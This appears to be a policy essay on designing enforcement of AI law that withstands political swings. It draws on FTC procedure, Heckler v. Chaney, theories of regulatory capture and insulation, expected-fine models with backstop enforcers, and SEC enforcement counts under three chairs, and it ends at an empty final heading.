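# Designing AI oversight that survives swings in political enforcement appetite

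## How an enforcement decision is made and where politics can enter

A law on artificial intelligence (AI), like any law that regulates business, works largely through enforcement. Officials look for violations, decide which ones to pursue, and seek orders or penalties against the companies responsible. In the United States, many of those officials work in federal agencies, and no agency can pursue every violation. Enforcement discretion is an agency's legal freedom to decide which violations to investigate, charge, settle or drop. The people who hold that discretion change with elections. An enforcement swing is a large change in how often or how hard an agency enforces an unchanged law, caused by a change in who holds power. A swing can lead to neglect, overreach or pressure on companies that are out of favour. Insulation is any legal arrangement that makes enforcement depend less on the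 wishes of those currently in office.

Career staff and political appointees share the work. Career staff are hired on merit through a slow process, are hard to fire, and stay from one administration to the next. Political appointees are chosen by the president or an agency head, have almost no protection from dismissal, and usually leave when the administration changes. Lewis (2024), a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, puts the number of civilian appointees at about 4,000, of whom about 1,340 need Senate confirmation. Other developed democracies have between a few dozen and a few hundred appointees.

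Several bodies can act against an AI company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive, unfair and anticompetitive practices in most industries. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and some other technology, and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes and brings antitrust and other civil suits. Each state has an attorney general, a chief legal officer (elected in 43 states) who can sue companies on behalf of residents. Private plaintiffs can sue too, most directly under a statute with a private right of action, which lets injured people or groups sue without waiting for the government. Any of these can serve as a backstop enforcer, one that can act against the same conduct when another does not, although preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can prevent states from acting. All of them can act against both frontier developers, which train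 the most capable general-purpose AI models, and small firms that build products on someone else's model.

### One case, from complaint to order

The FTC is a good example because its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices already covers AI products. Congress designed it as an independent agency, meant to act without presidential direction. It has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Says the President Can Fire FTC Commissioners*, a briefing by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The briefing says the president nominates the commissioners and picks the chair, and the Senate confirms the nominees. No more than three commissioners may come from one party. Only two now serve, both Republicans. President Trump fired the two Democrats in 2025, and in November 2026 he nominated a third Republican, Chris Mufarrige, according to Godoy (2026) in *Trump's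 latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to people with depression and advertises it as clinically tested, though nobody has tested it. A customer complains on the FTC's website. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), which govern FTC investigations, also allow a case to start with a request from Congress, another agency or the president. The customer does not become a party to any proceeding that follows, so she has no say inside the agency if it takes no action.

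The commission can open an investigation without a vote. It has delegated that power, within limits, to the director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, the director's deputies and associates, and the heads of regional offices. The chair chooses the director, currently Mufarrige, subject to the commission's approval, and a new chair usually wants a new director. Many of the officials below the director are career staff.

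Up to this point the company can decline to answer questions. To compel it, staff need a civil investigative demand, which is like a subpoena but can also require written answers. The commissioners must first pass a resolution authorising such demands, and then any one of them can sign one. A resolution can cover a whole topic, so staff do not always need a new one. The company has 20 days to ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and the commissioners rule within 40. If the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. Senior bureau staff can soften the demand's terms or extend its deadline without asking the commissioners.

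Outsiders see little of this, because investigations before a complaint are generally non-public, as the FTC (2025) notes in an overview of its powers. Bureau and regional directors can open or close a case without a vote. They can also leave it open but inactive. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must preserve its documents until the agency tells it that the investigation is over or until twelve months have passed since the last written communication from FTC staff. A later commission may take the matter up again at any time, but by then the documents may be gone, and the limitation period, the time after a violation within which an enforcer may bring a case, may have run out.

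If staff want to go ahead, they send the commissioners a proposed complaint. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Opportunity to submit a proposed consent order* (2025), a company can offer a settlement, which the commissioners consider alongside the complaint. The commissioners, all presidential nominees, each have one vote on whether they have "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. At other agencies, one person holds this power. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make a recommendation to the administrator, a presidential appointee, who can impose a fine or send a severe case to the Justice Department. In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021) describe those stages, and they found that political connections affected the penalties but not the choice of whom to investigate.

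A company that settles with the FTC signs a consent order. It does not have to admit liability, but it accepts limits on its future conduct and gives up its right to go to court. The commission normally takes public comments for thirty days before it decides whether to make the order final. If a company fights the case instead, it goes before an administrative law judge inside the agency, then the full commission, and only then a federal appeals court. The FTC can also go straight to a federal court for an injunction.

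The chatbot company will probably receive an order but no fine. Under the general ban on deception, civil penalties apply when a company breaches an existing order, a specific FTC rule, or a standard that the commission set in an earlier litigated case and that the company knew about. Even then, the FTC explains, it must win the penalty in federal court. An order issued this year will therefore have force in three years only if the commissioners at that time are willing to sue over a breach.

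The FTC can also cancel an order, because the FTC Act lets it reopen one when facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews, of giving its users the means to deceive, and that December an outgoing majority approved a consent order over two dissents. A year later the FTC announced a 2–0 vote to set the order aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* invokes the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to look for orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also argues that the complaint never described a violation, because the tool had honest uses and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review. Andrew Ferguson, by then the chairman, had made much the same argument in his 2024 dissent, so the reversal reflects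 a sincere legal disagreement as well as a change of president. Rytr consented to the reversal, which let the commission skip the usual notice and thirty-day reply.

### Why stopping a case is legally easier than bringing one

The customer who hears nothing back usually cannot sue the FTC to make it act, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985).

The case began when prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs that it had approved for medical purposes but not for executions. The FDA refused. An appeals court found the refusal unlawful and wanted the agency "to fulfill its statutory function", but all nine justices voted to reverse that decision.

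A person harmed by an agency's action or inaction can ordinarily ask a federal court to review it under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies operate. The Act exempts whatever is "committed to agency discretion by law", and the Supreme Court presumed that a refusal to enforce falls within this exemption. Justice Rehnquist gave several reasons. An agency must judge whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, and whether its staff and money would do more good elsewhere, and it knows more about these questions than a judge does. A refusal generally coerces nobody, whereas a decision to act gives a court something definite to examine. A refusal also resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive branch.

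Congress can overcome the presumption by giving firmer instructions. The opinion contrasts two statutes. A labour law says the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about a union election and "shall" sue on finding probable cause, and courts can review a refusal under that law. The food and drug law only authorises investigations, and the justices declined to read even its provision that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined as a duty to prosecute every violator. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* (2020) adds that the Court's test is based on its reading of a statute, not on the Constitution, so Congress could replace it, though courts might still find constitutional reasons to stay out of some cases.

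The justices left a few questions open, including whether courts can step in when an agency "consciously and expressly" adopts a policy so extreme that it abdicates its legal responsibilities. Such an exception could address the worst enforcement swings, but it is hard to use. An administration that has lost interest in a law need not announce a policy of ignoring it, because its appointees can close files one at a time and give a plausible reason for each. Courts have also been slow to find abdication where the stakes are high. A Justice Department brief recounts a case in which an appeals court applied *Heckler* to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates reactor safety, and rejected the claim. Justice Marshall saw the danger in 1985. He agreed that the FDA had acted within its discretion, but he would have let courts review refusals to enforce, with deference. He hoped that later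 judges would treat the presumption as a "relic", but they have not done so.

The law therefore makes it harder to pursue a case than to drop one. To get from the customer's complaint to a penalty, officials may need a resolution, a majority vote for a formal complaint, an order that survives appeal, a later breach of that order and a win in federal court. But a single director can close the file in private, and a judge is unlikely ever to require an explanation.

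Protection against overreach is better, though less complete than Rehnquist's reasoning suggests. A company can contest a complaint before a judge, but its costs begin much earlier, when the agency demands documents. Any objection to that demand goes first to the commissioners who authorised it. If the company settles to end the expense, it waives judicial review, so an unfounded case can change its behaviour without any court ruling on it.

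*Heckler* shields the agency, not the company. Dowd points out in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)* that people with legal standing may still sue the company themselves if some law gives them a claim.

### The levers of control

A president who wants to change the pattern of enforcement usually starts with appointments. Lewis reports near-consensus among scholars that large numbers of appointees let presidents move agency policy towards their preferences, with evidence from civil rights, environmental policy, workplace safety and antitrust. New presidents tend to place more appointees in agencies whose mission or staff lean politically in the opposite direction. But their control is limited because key Senate-confirmed posts are vacant 20 to 25 percent of the time and appointed leaders expect to stay two or three years at most. Agencies with many appointees also perform worse on a range of measures.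 Lewis still thinks some political presence is necessary for both performance and democratic accountability, which is a good reason not to treat every political influence on enforcement as a defect.

Much of a president's influence over appointed officials comes from the power to remove them. Until June 2026, the president could dismiss FTC commissioners only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty, not over policy. The Supreme Court then struck down this for-cause removal protection, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Wiley, says that greater presidential control makes FTC enforcement more responsive to changes of administration.

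Political influence through money and staffing leaves fewer traces. Congress sets an agency's budget, which limits how many investigators it can pay. Inside the FTC, the chair controls spending and decides who works on what. An agency that has lost the few people who understand how an AI model works will struggle to bring AI cases, even if its next commissioners are keen to. Replacing those people through merit hiring is slow, so cuts tend to outlast the administration that made them.

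The White House can also issue instructions. Besides the review of final orders that included Rytr's, it told the FTC to check that investigations begun under President Biden do not rest on legal theories that burden AI innovation, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. These investigations may include some that the public has never heard of.

Congress can pressure agencies too. Its committees hold hearings on how an agency runs a programme, but Heitz and colleagues describe informal talks between committee staff and senior agency officials as a more pervasive form of oversight. The Senate can also refuse to confirm a nominee, which is why, as Godoy reports, the administration was racing to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Legislators can use any of these means to press for leniency or a crackdown.

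### Priorities, activity and favouritism

Complaints about "politicised enforcement" conflate three things that require different evidence: a change in stated priorities, a general fall in enforcement activity, and favour or hostility towards particular firms.

Agencies state their priorities in speeches, plans and policy documents. Days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC released an AI policy statement that closely tracks the Trump administration's AI agenda, according to *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026). Such a document shows officials' intentions, which normally change after an election. New priorities can redirect enforcement effort without reducing it. With Mufarrige in charge of consumer protection, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order but also sued Uber, Amazon, Live Nation and Dollar General over alleged deceptive practices.

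Counts of investigations, cases or penalties can reveal a general fall in enforcement activity, but they can also mislead. The number of cases may drop because companies are breaking the law less, or because staff have moved from many small cases to a few large ones. A new administration also inherits half-finished cases, so its early totals partly reflect its predecessor's choices. And nobody outside the agency can count the investigations it never opened.

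An agency can favour or target particular firms without changing the total number of cases it brings, for example by sparing a donor or singling out a critic. To detect this, researchers have to compare firms that behaved alike but had different political ties, as Heitz and colleagues did for air pollution. A larger budget may reverse a fall in enforcement activity, but it does not prevent favouritism, and an agency with more investigators can also put more pressure on a company that the president dislikes.

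## Theories of why enforcement follows politics and what a second enforcer adds

Economists and political scientists disagree about whose wishes an agency follows when it enforces an unchanged law more or less often. Some say it follows the regulated industry, while others say it follows congressional committees, the coalition that wrote the statute, or the president. The answer affects how oversight should be designed, because a rule that stops a president from firing commissioners does little to protect an agency from an industry that has won over Congress.

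### Industries that want regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, and that officials run it mainly for the industries' benefit. An industry gains by using the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. Stigler expected any industry with enough political strength to use it to keep out new rivals, which is more attractive than a cash subsidy that every new firm would share. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He also found a pattern in state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States with long average rail hauls, where trucks threatened the railroads less, allowed heavier trucks.

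Voters put up with this because a compact group of producers can organise to lobby and finance campaigns far more easily than a mass of poorly informed consumers can. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, as ProMarket (2021) explains.

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) turned Stigler's account into a formal model and found that the costs of using politics limit both the size of the winning group and its gains. The more an industry takes, the more opposition it provokes and the more it must spend to quiet that opposition. Officials who weigh these pressures will usually not give any group everything it wants.

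An industry's influence need not lead to weak enforcement. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, whose costs large firms can bear much more easily than small ones. By the same logic, a large frontier developer might welcome strict enforcement of an expensive rule that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

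Critics mainly object that Stigler claimed too much. According to the retrospective in ProMarket, Congress and regulators dismantled controls on entry and prices in trucking, airlines and other industries within about a decade of his article, though those controls were supposed to benefit the incumbents. The 1970s also brought extensive consumer and environmental regulation that his theory does not easily explain. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought the economists' theory the most promising one available but saw significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence. The theory also has trouble explaining the timing of changes in enforcement. An industry's interests rarely change when a new administration takes office, so if enforcement drops soon after an election, the explanation has to include the new officeholders.

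### Committees that steer without hearings

Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, added a legislature to Stigler's and Peltzman's approach and tested it on the FTC, following a shorter account in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982). They pointed out that Congress would hold few oversight hearings and give budgets and appointments only a cursory look even if its control were perfect, although many observers then took these as signs that it had lost control of the agency. An agency that knows a committee can cut its budget, influence its appointments or publicly humiliate its leaders will usually comply, so the committee will seldom need to do any of these things.

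To tell the two theories apart, they compared the FTC's mix of cases from 1964 to 1976 with the politics of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it, measured by ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group. When the subcommittee's ratings were high, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under older statutes such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses.

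In 1977, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it the year before, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979. The FTC was still pursuing many proceedings that the old members had encouraged, and its new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the committee that those members dominated. Congress held hostile hearings in 1979 and over the next two years halted the FTC's most controversial investigations, along with a proposed rule on advertising to children. Weingast and Moran read this as a new committee reversing its predecessor's policy. If they are right, a change in a few Senate seats can swing enforcement even when the president stays the same.

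The political scientist Terry Moe criticised this work in 1987. According to adambrown.info's *Moe*, a set of student notes, he argued that these theories assume congressional control and illustrate how it might work, but do not show that anyone should expect it. He also argued that they neglect the other institutions that influence agencies. The FTC results cover only the share of cases under each law, so they show the agency's priorities but not whether it enforced less overall or favoured particular companies.

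### Procedures that outlast a bargain

A congressional committee's threats against an agency work only if Congress can carry them out. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why Congress often can't, even when everyone can see what the agency is doing.

Suppose that strictness of enforcement runs from 0 to 10. The House would like 8, the Senate 7 and the president 3, and they agree on a law that implies 6. Agency officials then enforce it at 4. The president prefers 4 to 6, so he will veto any bill that restores the bargain. In fact, officials can choose any level from 3 to 8 without fear of correction, because at least one of the three will like the change. If they go as low as 1, all three will want stricter enforcement, but the president will accept nothing above 5, which is as far from his ideal as 1 is. The original 6 is out of reach,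 though nobody's preferences have changed. (The model leaves out veto overrides.)

McCubbins and colleagues concluded that a coalition should constrain the agency in advance. Legislators who know exactly what they want can write it into the statute. When the right policy depends on facts not yet known, they can instead choose procedures that favour the groups they meant to help. For example, they can decide who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas the chemicals law of the time required the government to show that a product was dangerous. Other procedures slow the agency down and make it announce its plans, which gives the coalition time to object. McCubbins and colleagues expected a well-designed agency to run on "autopilot", changing policy only when the groups it served changed their minds.

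They also describe a less demanding substitute for constant oversight, the "fire alarm". Legislators make it easy for the people a law protects to detect and report violations of the bargain, and then act only on complaints. This works only if someone follows up, and as the chatbot customer's case showed, a complaint can reach the FTC and go no further. A private right of action gives the person who complains some power to act, by letting them sue.

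Woods raises one objection, using a survey of state administrators. Where agencies had to carry out analyses such as cost-benefit tests before making rules, administrators reported that elected officials had less influence over the rules' content, not more. The theory also fits rulemaking better than enforcement. To make a new rule, an agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons, but an official who wants to drop a case may only have to close a file. Procedures that delay action can therefore protect a statute from an overzealous agency but not from a neglectful one.

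### Politicians who expect to lose

For Moe, the danger is that a group that wins power can design an agency as it likes, but its opponents may control it after the next election. So the winners write detailed mandates, limit political oversight, staff the agency with professionals who will defend their autonomy, and give the courts a larger role. They accept a clumsier agency so that their opponents will find it hard to redirect. Moe thought this works in the United States because new laws are so hard to pass that old ones tend to survive. It works much less well in a parliamentary system, where a new majority can legislate easily.

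De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, objected that Moe treated electoral uncertainty as a constant. In his model, chance decides which of two parties holds power in each period. The party in power runs its own programme and may overturn its rival's. A party gets 1 if only its own programme stands and 0 if only its rival's does. If both stand, each party gets β, a number between 0 and 1. Each party spares the other's programme until the other breaks the truce, and then retaliates forever. Let γ be a party's chance of holding power in any period, and δ the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. The truce is worthwhile for that party if

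β ≥ 1 − δ(1 − γ).

With δ at 0.9 and even odds of winning, β must be at least 0.55. For a party with a 90 percent chance of winning each time, β must be at least 0.91, because the party has little retaliation to fear. Close competition therefore makes restraint easier, contrary to what one might infer from Moe.

De Figueiredo modeled insulation as having drawbacks for the party that chooses it, and found that when the election outcome is fairly predictable, only the likely loser insulates. Moe's examples fit this pattern, since environmentalists and consumer groups rarely held power and had good reason to lock in whatever they won. A coalition that expects to govern for a long time has less reason to accept the drawbacks, so conditions that favor passing an AI law may not favor insulating its enforcement.

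*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) points out another weakness of insulation in both Moe's theory and that of McCubbins and colleagues. The election that brings the feared opponents to power may also give them the votes to repeal the protections. Lewis thought insulated agencies survive partly because Congress likes them. Presidents have less influence over these agencies, so they should stay closer to the views of the typical member of Congress, which change more slowly than the White House does.

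Lewis tested whether insulated agencies last longer, using data on 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 59 percent of which had ended by 1997. Agencies created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive fifty years than those created by executive action. Fixed terms and party-balance rules were also associated with longer lives, after controls for an agency's function and for whether the parties divided control of government when it began. However, Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed, rather than showed, that insulated agencies stay close to Congress on policy.

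An agency can also survive without enforcing much. Lewis cites work by Snyder and Weingast, who found that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments in about two years on average, despite its members' fixed terms. He also warns that insulation makes the executive branch harder for presidents to manage over time, because the agencies presidents control least tend to last longest.

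Officials inside an agency can also insulate its decisions from political change. Feinstein and Nou found in *Strategic Subdelegation* that appointees hand more power to civil servants who share their views, particularly in the last months before the other party takes over. This can keep cases going after the appointees leave, though the new leaders can often take the power back.

### What a company does when enforcement swings

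All these theories are about officials. Whether a swing in enforcement changes what companies do depends on the chance of punishment and the size of the penalty. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and the fine for operating without it is $100 million. A company that cares only about expected cost will install the safeguard if the chance of a fine is above 10 percent.

The law and the $100 million fine are the same under both administrations. Under a strict one, the company has a 20 percent chance of being fined, so the expected fine is $20 million and it complies. Under a lax one, the chance is 2 percent and the expected fine is $2 million, so it does not comply.

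Now let the limitation period reach into the next presidential term, with even odds that the successor is strict. If the lax administration does nothing, the next one will punish the violation with a probability halfway between 20 and 2 percent, or 11 percent. The total chance is

2% + 98% × 11% = 12.78%.

The expected fine is $12.78 million, so the company complies even in a lax term, but only by a thin margin. It goes back to violating if the odds of a strict successor fall below about 34 percent, or if the later fine would arrive after four years and the company discounts future costs by more than about 7.7 percent a year. An executive who expects to leave before the fine arrives may discount it much more heavily. The calculation also assumes that the next administration can still find the evidence.

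A backstop enforcer can act during the lax term itself. Add three of them, each with an independent 10 percent chance of acting and able to impose the same fine, and suppose that the company pays only once. All four enforcers fail to act with probability 0.98 × 0.9³, so the chance of punishment is

1 − 0.98 × 0.9³ ≈ 28.6%.

The three backstops also make the expected fine depend less on who is president. Under a strict administration, the chance of a fine would be 41.7 percent. The expected fine would therefore be about $42 million under a strict administration and $29 million under a lenient one, instead of $20 million and $2 million.

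But suppose all three are state enforcers, and Congress disables them all with a single preemption statute. Under a lax administration, the chance of punishment then falls back to 2 percent, and adding more states would not raise it.

| Backstop enforcers | All can act | One statute disables all | One statute disables all but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 2% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 2% | 11.8% |
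| 6 | 47.9% | 2% | 11.8% |

One backup enforcer is enough to make this company comply, and the others are useful mainly if that one fails. The law is protected when at least one enforcer can keep working after a statute, court ruling or budget cut stops the others. Once someone exploits a weakness that six enforcers share, they protect the law less than a single enforcer without that weakness would.

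Backstops can fail together in less obvious ways. If all three wait for evidence from the same federal investigation, they will tend to act in the same cases. In the extreme case, either all three act or none does, and the chance of punishment is 11.8 percent, the same as with only one backstop.

Stigler's theory suggests that companies will look for such a weakness. With three working backstops, this company spends $10 million on the safeguard. After a statute disables them, it skips the safeguard and faces an expected fine of $2 million, so the statute is worth $8 million to it. Ten such companies would gain $80 million from one act of Congress. Without that act, they would have to win over each enforcer separately. Legislation is hard to pass, as Moe's argument assumes, and this gives the backstops some protection until a coalition passes such a bill.

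### Where the example is too simple

Not all companies weigh risk this way. A cautious one may comply even when the chance of a fine is well under 10 percent. A start-up with only $40 million may ignore even a strict administration. It cannot lose more than it has, so a 20 percent chance of losing everything costs it $8 million on average, and larger fines would not change its decision. When harm is irreversible, an enforcer's power to stop the conduct beforehand matters more than its power to collect money years afterwards.

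Adding enforcers can also deter too much. With a strict administration and three backstops, the expected fine is about $42 million. If the violation would cause $25 million of harm, the company would spend up to $42 million to prevent it. If the law is vague, the company may also abandon useful, legal products. Independent enforcers also raise the chance of abuse. If each of four has a 5 percent chance of bringing an unfounded case against a company, the chance that at least one does so is about 18.5 percent. Backstops therefore work best where the law is clear and a court can dismiss a weak case early.

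The example also ignores settlements. A lax administration could accept $1 million from the company and release all later federal claims over the violation. That would eliminate the 11 percent chance of punishment in the next term, and the company would have paid a tenth of the cost of the safeguard. A long limitation period is little use if the current enforcer can release the claims its successor would bring. A state or private plaintiff that did not sign the settlement may still be able to sue, unless the settlement or the statute extinguishes its claim.

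## Counts of cases before and after changes of party and leadership

If enforcement follows politics, the number of cases agencies bring should change after new officials take over. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested this by checking whether an agency's inspections, cases or penalties rise or fall when control changes.

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined seven federal agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years and found that all seven responded to political control. Appointments had more influence than changes in budgets, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganisations. The president nominates senior officials and the Senate confirms them, so the finding does not settle whether agencies follow the president or Congress. The study also covers only one change of party. Reagan had promised to cut regulation, so a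 less dramatic election might have had smaller effects.

### Enforcement that did not follow the White House

*Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (Wood, 1988) had already found an agency that was harder to control. Wood studied the EPA's enforcement of air pollution law between 1977 and 1985, using a statistical method that estimates how far an event moves a series away from its usual pattern. He concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency whose staff have substantial resources and are eager to use them. Such staff can even push enforcement in the opposite direction to what their superiors want. A year later, the political scientist Brian Cook challenged the study's design and tests in a published exchange with Wood, *Principal-Agent Models of Political Control of Bureaucracy* (Cook and Wood, 1989). Even if Wood was right, staff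 need money and people to resist in this way, and a determined administration can cut both.

Criminal cases may also swing less than civil ones. Ozymy, Menard and Jarrell (2021), in *Persistence or Partisanship*, collected 2,588 criminal prosecutions from EPA investigations between 1983 and 2019. Outcomes were not consistently harsher under Democratic presidents or much lighter under Republicans. Ozymy and colleagues thought the trends had more to do with shrinking budgets, an increasingly professional enforcement process and the agency's commitment to deterring serious crimes.

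The data start in the year that Anne Gorsuch, whom Reagan had appointed to reduce enforcement, resigned as head of the EPA. They therefore miss most of the period when a swing was most likely. The EPA also tends to save criminal enforcement for serious offences, and few administrations want to be seen declining to prosecute a company that deliberately poisoned a river. Swings are probably larger where officials have more borderline cases to choose from.

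### The SEC under three chairs

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, publishes enough data to follow a recent change of leadership closely. Its fiscal year runs from October to September. Fiscal 2024 was the last full year under Gary Gensler, President Biden's chair, who stepped down on January 20, 2025. Mark Uyeda was acting chair until Paul Atkins took over in April, so fiscal 2026 was Atkins's first full year.

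| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Standalone actions | 431 | 303 | 235 |
| Actions against public companies and subsidiaries | about 80 | 56 | 16 |
| Money ordered | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Money returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

The overall totals and dollar amounts come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Standalone actions are new cases, unlike "follow-on" proceedings, which bar someone from the industry after an earlier conviction or injunction. *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller, 2026) gives the standalone figures for the first two years, and the SEC (2026) gives the third. The public-company figures come from a database run by New York University (NYU) and the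 consultancy Cornerstone Research. The database starts in fiscal 2010, and its previous low was 37, according to *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026).

The dollar totals are a poor measure of how hard the SEC was working. The jump in fiscal 2025 came largely from a final judgment in a Ponzi scheme case that the SEC brought in 2009, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency 'Resets'* (2026). The SEC's adjusted figure for that year is $2.7 billion. The money returned to investors rose sharply in the year with the fewest cases, probably because much of it came from older cases.

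The SEC does not always bring fewer cases under a Republican president. *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (Huffman and Jindra, 2026) lists 821 actions in fiscal 2018 and 862 in fiscal 2019, when the chair was Jay Clayton, a first-term Trump appointee. Both totals exceed the highest annual total under Gensler, which was 783. Predicting enforcement from the president's party alone would therefore have failed in 2018, although it would have worked in 2026.

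### The rush before a handover

The SEC usually brings fewer cases in a year when its leadership changes. The 30 percent fall in public-company cases in fiscal 2025 was in line with earlier transitions, according to NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%*, but the timing was unusual. The SEC brought 52 of the year's 56 cases before Gensler left and only four afterwards, the most under an outgoing chair and the fewest under an incoming one in any transition year since at least fiscal 2013. *SEED Findings on the SEC Enforcement Actions against Public Companies* (Carmy-Wiechman and Patti, 2025) counts a record 29 cases between October and December, so the SEC must have brought another 23 in the first three weeks of January.

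Standalone cases of all kinds show a similar but weaker pattern. King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 173 of the year's 303 cases before the inauguration on January 20. That is about 11 a week before that date and fewer than four a week afterwards.

A rush like this makes the next chair's record look worse than it is, because it raises the earlier count and uses up cases the new chair might have filed. A fairer comparison is between Atkins's first full fiscal year and those of earlier chairs.

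| First half of fiscal year | All actions, per Huffman and Jindra | Standalone actions, per Hodgkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Clayton's first full year) | 243 | 145 |
| 2022 (Gensler's first full year) | 231 | 120 |
| 2025 (mostly Gensler's last months) | 312 | 201 |
| 2026 (Atkins's first full year) | 92 | 67 |

The total under Atkins was 71 percent lower than in the first half of fiscal 2025 and about 60 percent lower than in Clayton's and Gensler's first full years. Standalone actions were 44 to 54 percent lower than in those first full years.

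Adding fiscal 2025 and 2026 together also removes the effect of the rush, since filing a case early only moves it from one year to the other. The SEC brought 804 actions in those two years, or 402 a year. It averaged about 746 a year from fiscal 2018 to 2024.

When only the 2025 figures were out, the NYU law professor Stephen Choi, who co-wrote the public-company report, gave CFO Dive three possible explanations for the low numbers under the new leadership. The transition might have been unusually disruptive, Gensler's surge might have emptied the pipeline, or enforcement might not be a priority for Atkins. The first two effects should fade with time, and to some extent they did. Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson (2026) estimate in *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture Of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* that the SEC brought 60 actions between April and June 2026, up from 37 in the same months of 2025. Their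 consultancy, the Brattle Group, estimates that the SEC brought another 99 in September, normally the busiest month, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026).

Brattle's estimates imply about 215 actions in the second half of fiscal 2026, well above the 144 a year earlier. But in the seven years before fiscal 2025, the lowest second-half total was 434. A 43-day government shutdown held back cases in October and November 2025, but it cannot easily explain why there were also so few in the spring and summer. Disruption and a shortage of cases in preparation therefore account for at most part of the decline.

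Outgoing officials may also file early because closing an investigation can go unnoticed, whereas dropping a case already in court is public. The new leadership still dismissed seven of Gensler's cases that involved crypto assets, according to King & Spalding, and counts of new cases do not include such dismissals. The first dismissal in the public-company database was the case against the exchange Coinbase, in February 2025. *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026*, by Gilley, Lazur and Schweitzer, found three dismissals in that database under the new administration and no others in at least 16 years.

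### Why counts of the same six months disagree

Four published counts of SEC enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 range from five to 92. All four are defensible, but they include different cases. Huffman and Jindra counted every type of action and found 92. Hodgkins and colleagues (67) and King & Spalding (60) left out follow-on proceedings and cases against companies that failed to file their regular reports. Gilley and colleagues found five because they counted only cases against companies traded on major US exchanges and their subsidiaries.

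The two law firms' totals differ even though both say they excluded the same things. The SEC had not yet published official figures for the period, so each firm read the public releases and classified the cases itself. Hodgkins and colleagues found two market manipulation cases and called the decline in that category perhaps the most surprising. King & Spalding found six and reported an uptick in the category's share. With so few cases, classifying a few differently can change whether the category appears to rise or fall.

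Outside counts can also miss cases. Brattle estimated 308 cases for the whole of fiscal 2026, 40 fewer than the official figure. That gap is large, but far too small to explain the overall decline.

Even the official totals are hard to compare from year to year. The 456 actions in fiscal 2025 included 303 standalone actions, 69 follow-on actions and 84 others that seem to be cases over late or missing filings. In fiscal 2026, standalone and follow-on actions make up all 348, although Huffman and Jindra had found about four late-filing cases in the first half of the year. Either the SEC almost stopped bringing these cases or it now counts them elsewhere. Standalone actions fell by 22 percent and the total by 24 percent, but these figures are close only because a rise in follow-on actions, from 69 to 113, partly offset the loss of the 84 other actions.

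### Fewer cases or better ones

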